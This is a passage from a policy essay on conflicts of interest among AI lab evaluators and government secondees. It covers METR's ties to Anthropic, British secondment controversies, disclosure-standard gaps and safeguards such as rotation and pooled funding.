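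Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of shares in her lab. To advise the government for six weeks, she might have to sell them or stay out of any matter that affects the lab, and the rules could still restrict her work after she left government. She may well decline. Her employer may also refuse to lend her, because it needs her most during a crisis.

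LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. They would serve as Special Government Employees, a legal category for temporary staff. The US Army set a small precedent in June 2025, when it commissioned technology executives from companies including Meta and OpenAI as part-time reserve officers. LawAI also suggests keeping experts on retainer, or opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

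A reserve corps would deal with slow hiring and clearance, but its members would still own shares in their labs. If the crisis began at a researcher's own lab, she would know more about the model than anyone in government and would also lose the most if officials shut it down. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a rule from medicine that would partly address this conflict. When two American heart associations write their guidelines, a panellist with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a lent expert could explain how a model works and leave the decision about it to officials who own no shares in the lab. LawAI's interviews explain well why agencies struggle to recruit, but they do not test whether lent experts favour their employers, so the case for such a rule rests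 on experience in other fields.

### The British dispute

Britain has had an argument about secondees who help write policy. In March 2026 the news site openDemocracy published *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an investigation into staff from think tanks and companies who had worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department makes AI policy and houses the UK AI Security Institute.

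The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consulting firm, paid for its senior policy adviser Tom Westgarth to work in the department for 11 months from November 2024. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had advised on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and given "strategic steer" on its priorities. The institute replied that he had announced the secondment publicly at the time.

The other main case is Laura Gilbert, a senior civil servant who had led a government AI team. She left, then returned to the department as a secondee to hand the team over to her interim replacement, and after four months went to the Tony Blair Institute as its head of AI. Gilbert said that the Ellison Institute of Technology had seconded her, while openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired her and sent her back. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, founded the Ellison Institute and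 is a major donor to the Tony Blair Institute.

openDemocracy saw a potential loophole here in the rules on what civil servants may do after they leave. In a letter about another official who wanted to work for the Tony Blair Institute, the Civil Service Commission (2026) explains that these rules guard against concerns that the prospect of reward influenced someone's official duties. The conditions it attaches to new jobs often forbid lobbying former colleagues. Such a ban does little if the former official comes back as a colleague, with a desk in the department and another organisation paying the salary.

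Faculty, the firm that now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, also lent staff. During the 2024 election campaign, a Faculty employee spent a day a week for two months in the office of Peter Kyle, then Labour's spokesman on technology. Labour declared this as a donation in kind worth £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated to be around £600 an hour. After Kyle became technology secretary, Faculty sent someone to his department for four months. Faculty later won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million.

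Those contracts came from other departments, and openDemocracy did not show that any secondee had changed a decision to benefit an employer. But the government refused to say what Faculty's secondee had worked on, so nobody outside can rule that out. Jim Killock of the campaign group Open Rights Group said officials who know how to do the bidding of large technology companies were helping to lock Britain into dependence on them. A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and said the usual rules on propriety and ethics applied to every secondee. Both positions would be easier to judge if the department published each secondee's employer, source of pay, tasks and end date.

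Labour's declaration of the £36,000 is also a useful precedent for evaluators. If a lab lent METR an engineer and kept paying the salary, METR would be receiving a gift from a company it assesses, even if it received no money. To keep its rule against funding from AI companies, METR would have to pay the engineer itself. It would also need to keep the engineer out of any assessment of the lab and away from rival labs' secrets, since the engineer would eventually return to the lab.

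### Whether METR can check Anthropic

People can have divided loyalties even with one employer. Evaluators may have friends at the lab or hope to work there, and their organisation may need the lab's goodwill. For such reasons, Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns METR's social ties to AI labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that the accountant's managers would also need to be free of such ties. By that standard METR would probably have to withdraw. It is unclear from the disclosure how many staff have such ties and whether any of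 them assess the company where their friends work. METR could settle this with an outside review, which Gyges suggests an accounting firm could do.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a good objection to Dario Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, whose team at a single large bank can be more than twice the size of METR's at Anthropic. Size matters less when METR checks one defined claim, such as whether a training run rewarded a certain behaviour. METR has also recently raised a lot of money, which can solve part of the problem.

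The source of that money is also disputed. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs, but it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the labs' models. Gyges replies that tokens are the labs' main product and are worth cash. METR could probably remove this tie by paying for the tokens. The free use it received for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, which is small compared with the $71 million it had just raised, though its total use is surely larger.

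The links through METR's donors are harder to remove. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges reports that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total. METR could do without a donor of that size, so this tie looks less dangerous than METR's dependence on access.

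Anthropic can end that access at any time, and METR knows it. This is the best supported of Gyges's objections, because METR has admitted that worry about future invitations affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report.

METR has not always wanted the role that Amodei's comparison gives it. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could not tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect a release. It also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, because OpenAI had not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 or see the final version. By the autumn of 2026 METR could read internal data and publish its conclusions, which largely removed two of these shortcomings. But it still lacked a bank supervisor's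 most important power, because Anthropic had no duty to act on what it found. Gyges blames METR for letting the comparison stand.

In May 2026, METR published a criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research, which is some evidence that the company has not simply captured METR. A sceptic can answer that METR still agreed with the low-risk conclusion, so the criticism did the company little harm. A report that might force Anthropic to hold back a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

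Leicht accepts much of the worry about capture but considers it a much bigger problem while labs can choose whether anyone evaluates them. The government mandate he proposes would let evaluators become more adversarial, and official recognition would help them recruit. These changes would address Gyges's concern about revocable access and part of the concern about staffing. They would not address the influence of friendships or donors, and Leicht calls social capture an open problem.

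Gyges and Leicht agree that a lab should not be able to dismiss the people who check it, but they differ over whether METR should do the work in the meantime. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers. A large audit firm would probably have fewer friends at Constellation, but it would know less about how models misbehave, and such firms are usually paid by the companies they examine. METR's familiarity with the labs helps it understand what it reads there, so a ban on everyone with ties to the labs would remove some of the best evaluators along with the most conflicted ones.

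### What disclosure forms miss

Evaluators can at least declare their ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised September's open letter, has a standard for such declarations, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in it. On its checklist, evaluators state whether their evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

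Bak-Coleman gives examples from METR. The checklist for its autumn assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although METR disclosed job talks elsewhere in the same report. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

An evaluator's funding from a lab's competitor may also go unnoticed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 also covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse but has no specific question about a sibling's shares, and it does not require disclosure of the stakes that an evaluator's donors hold in AI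 companies.

Research on credit-rating agencies suggests that the hope of a job can encourage flattery as well as good work. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts who later joined companies they rated had rated those companies more favourably than other agencies did. But Elisabeth Kempf found in *The Job Rating Game* (2020) that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts. An AI evaluator who wants to join a lab has reason to impress it with technical skill, but much less reason to report findings that would embarrass its leaders.

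### Which bias each safeguard removes

Each of the usual safeguards works against a different source of bias.

| Safeguard | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation between labs | Friendships formed on the job; getting used to one lab's habits | Older friendships; the organisation's wish for another invitation | Loss of detailed knowledge |
| Cooling-off period before joining a lab | Hope of a job there soon | Hope of a job later, or at another lab | Harder recruitment |
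| Ban on equity | Personal gain from the lab's success | Stakes held by relatives or donors | Excludes former lab staff who won't sell their shares |
| Several evaluators | One organisation's blind spots or fear of giving offence | Whatever they all have in common | More staff time and more people with secrets |
| Outside funding | Fear of losing the lab's money | Donors' interests; reliance on free models | Someone else has to pay |
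| Legal right of access | Fear of losing access | Friendships; reliance on the officials who choose the evaluator | Needs a law or a firm official demand |

The evidence is strongest for changing who chooses and pays the evaluator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

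The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund achieved alone. It also concerned a quantity that someone else could measure again, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe. Even so, it supports Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, and it suggests that a pool isn't enough if the lab still chooses the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) differs from METR on payment, saying that evaluators should receive fair pay and manage conflicts through clear policies. A common fund could pay evaluators fairly without making their income depend on one lab.

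Rotation needs many people. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years and stay away for another five. If METR kept six people at Anthropic, replaced them every year and barred them from returning for five years, it would need 36 people for that lab alone, about as many as its whole staff. Three-year postings with a three-year gap would need only 12. Those 12 could cover two labs if each group of six swapped labs every three years, but each person would then know one company's secrets while working at its rival.

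Cooling-off periods can also make recruitment harder. American auditors generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a company they audited. A year may be too short in AI because the evaluator's report would still be recent, but a nonprofit researcher who could earn several times as much at a lab might refuse a posting that ruled out such a job for five years. Evaluation organizations could pay staff more in return for a longer wait, but the money would again have to come from somewhere other than the lab. The rule should also cover moves in the other direction, so that people who have just left a lab don't assess decisions they helped to make.

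Using several evaluators helps only if they would make different mistakes. If three organisations each have a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they share the same friends, donors and assumptions, it could remain close to 30%. OpenAI's four assessors differ in their technical skills, but most of the field comes from the same small community around San Francisco. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A team of accountants or former nuclear inspectors would need a long time to learn how a frontier model works, but it might ask questions that nobody at Constellation would.
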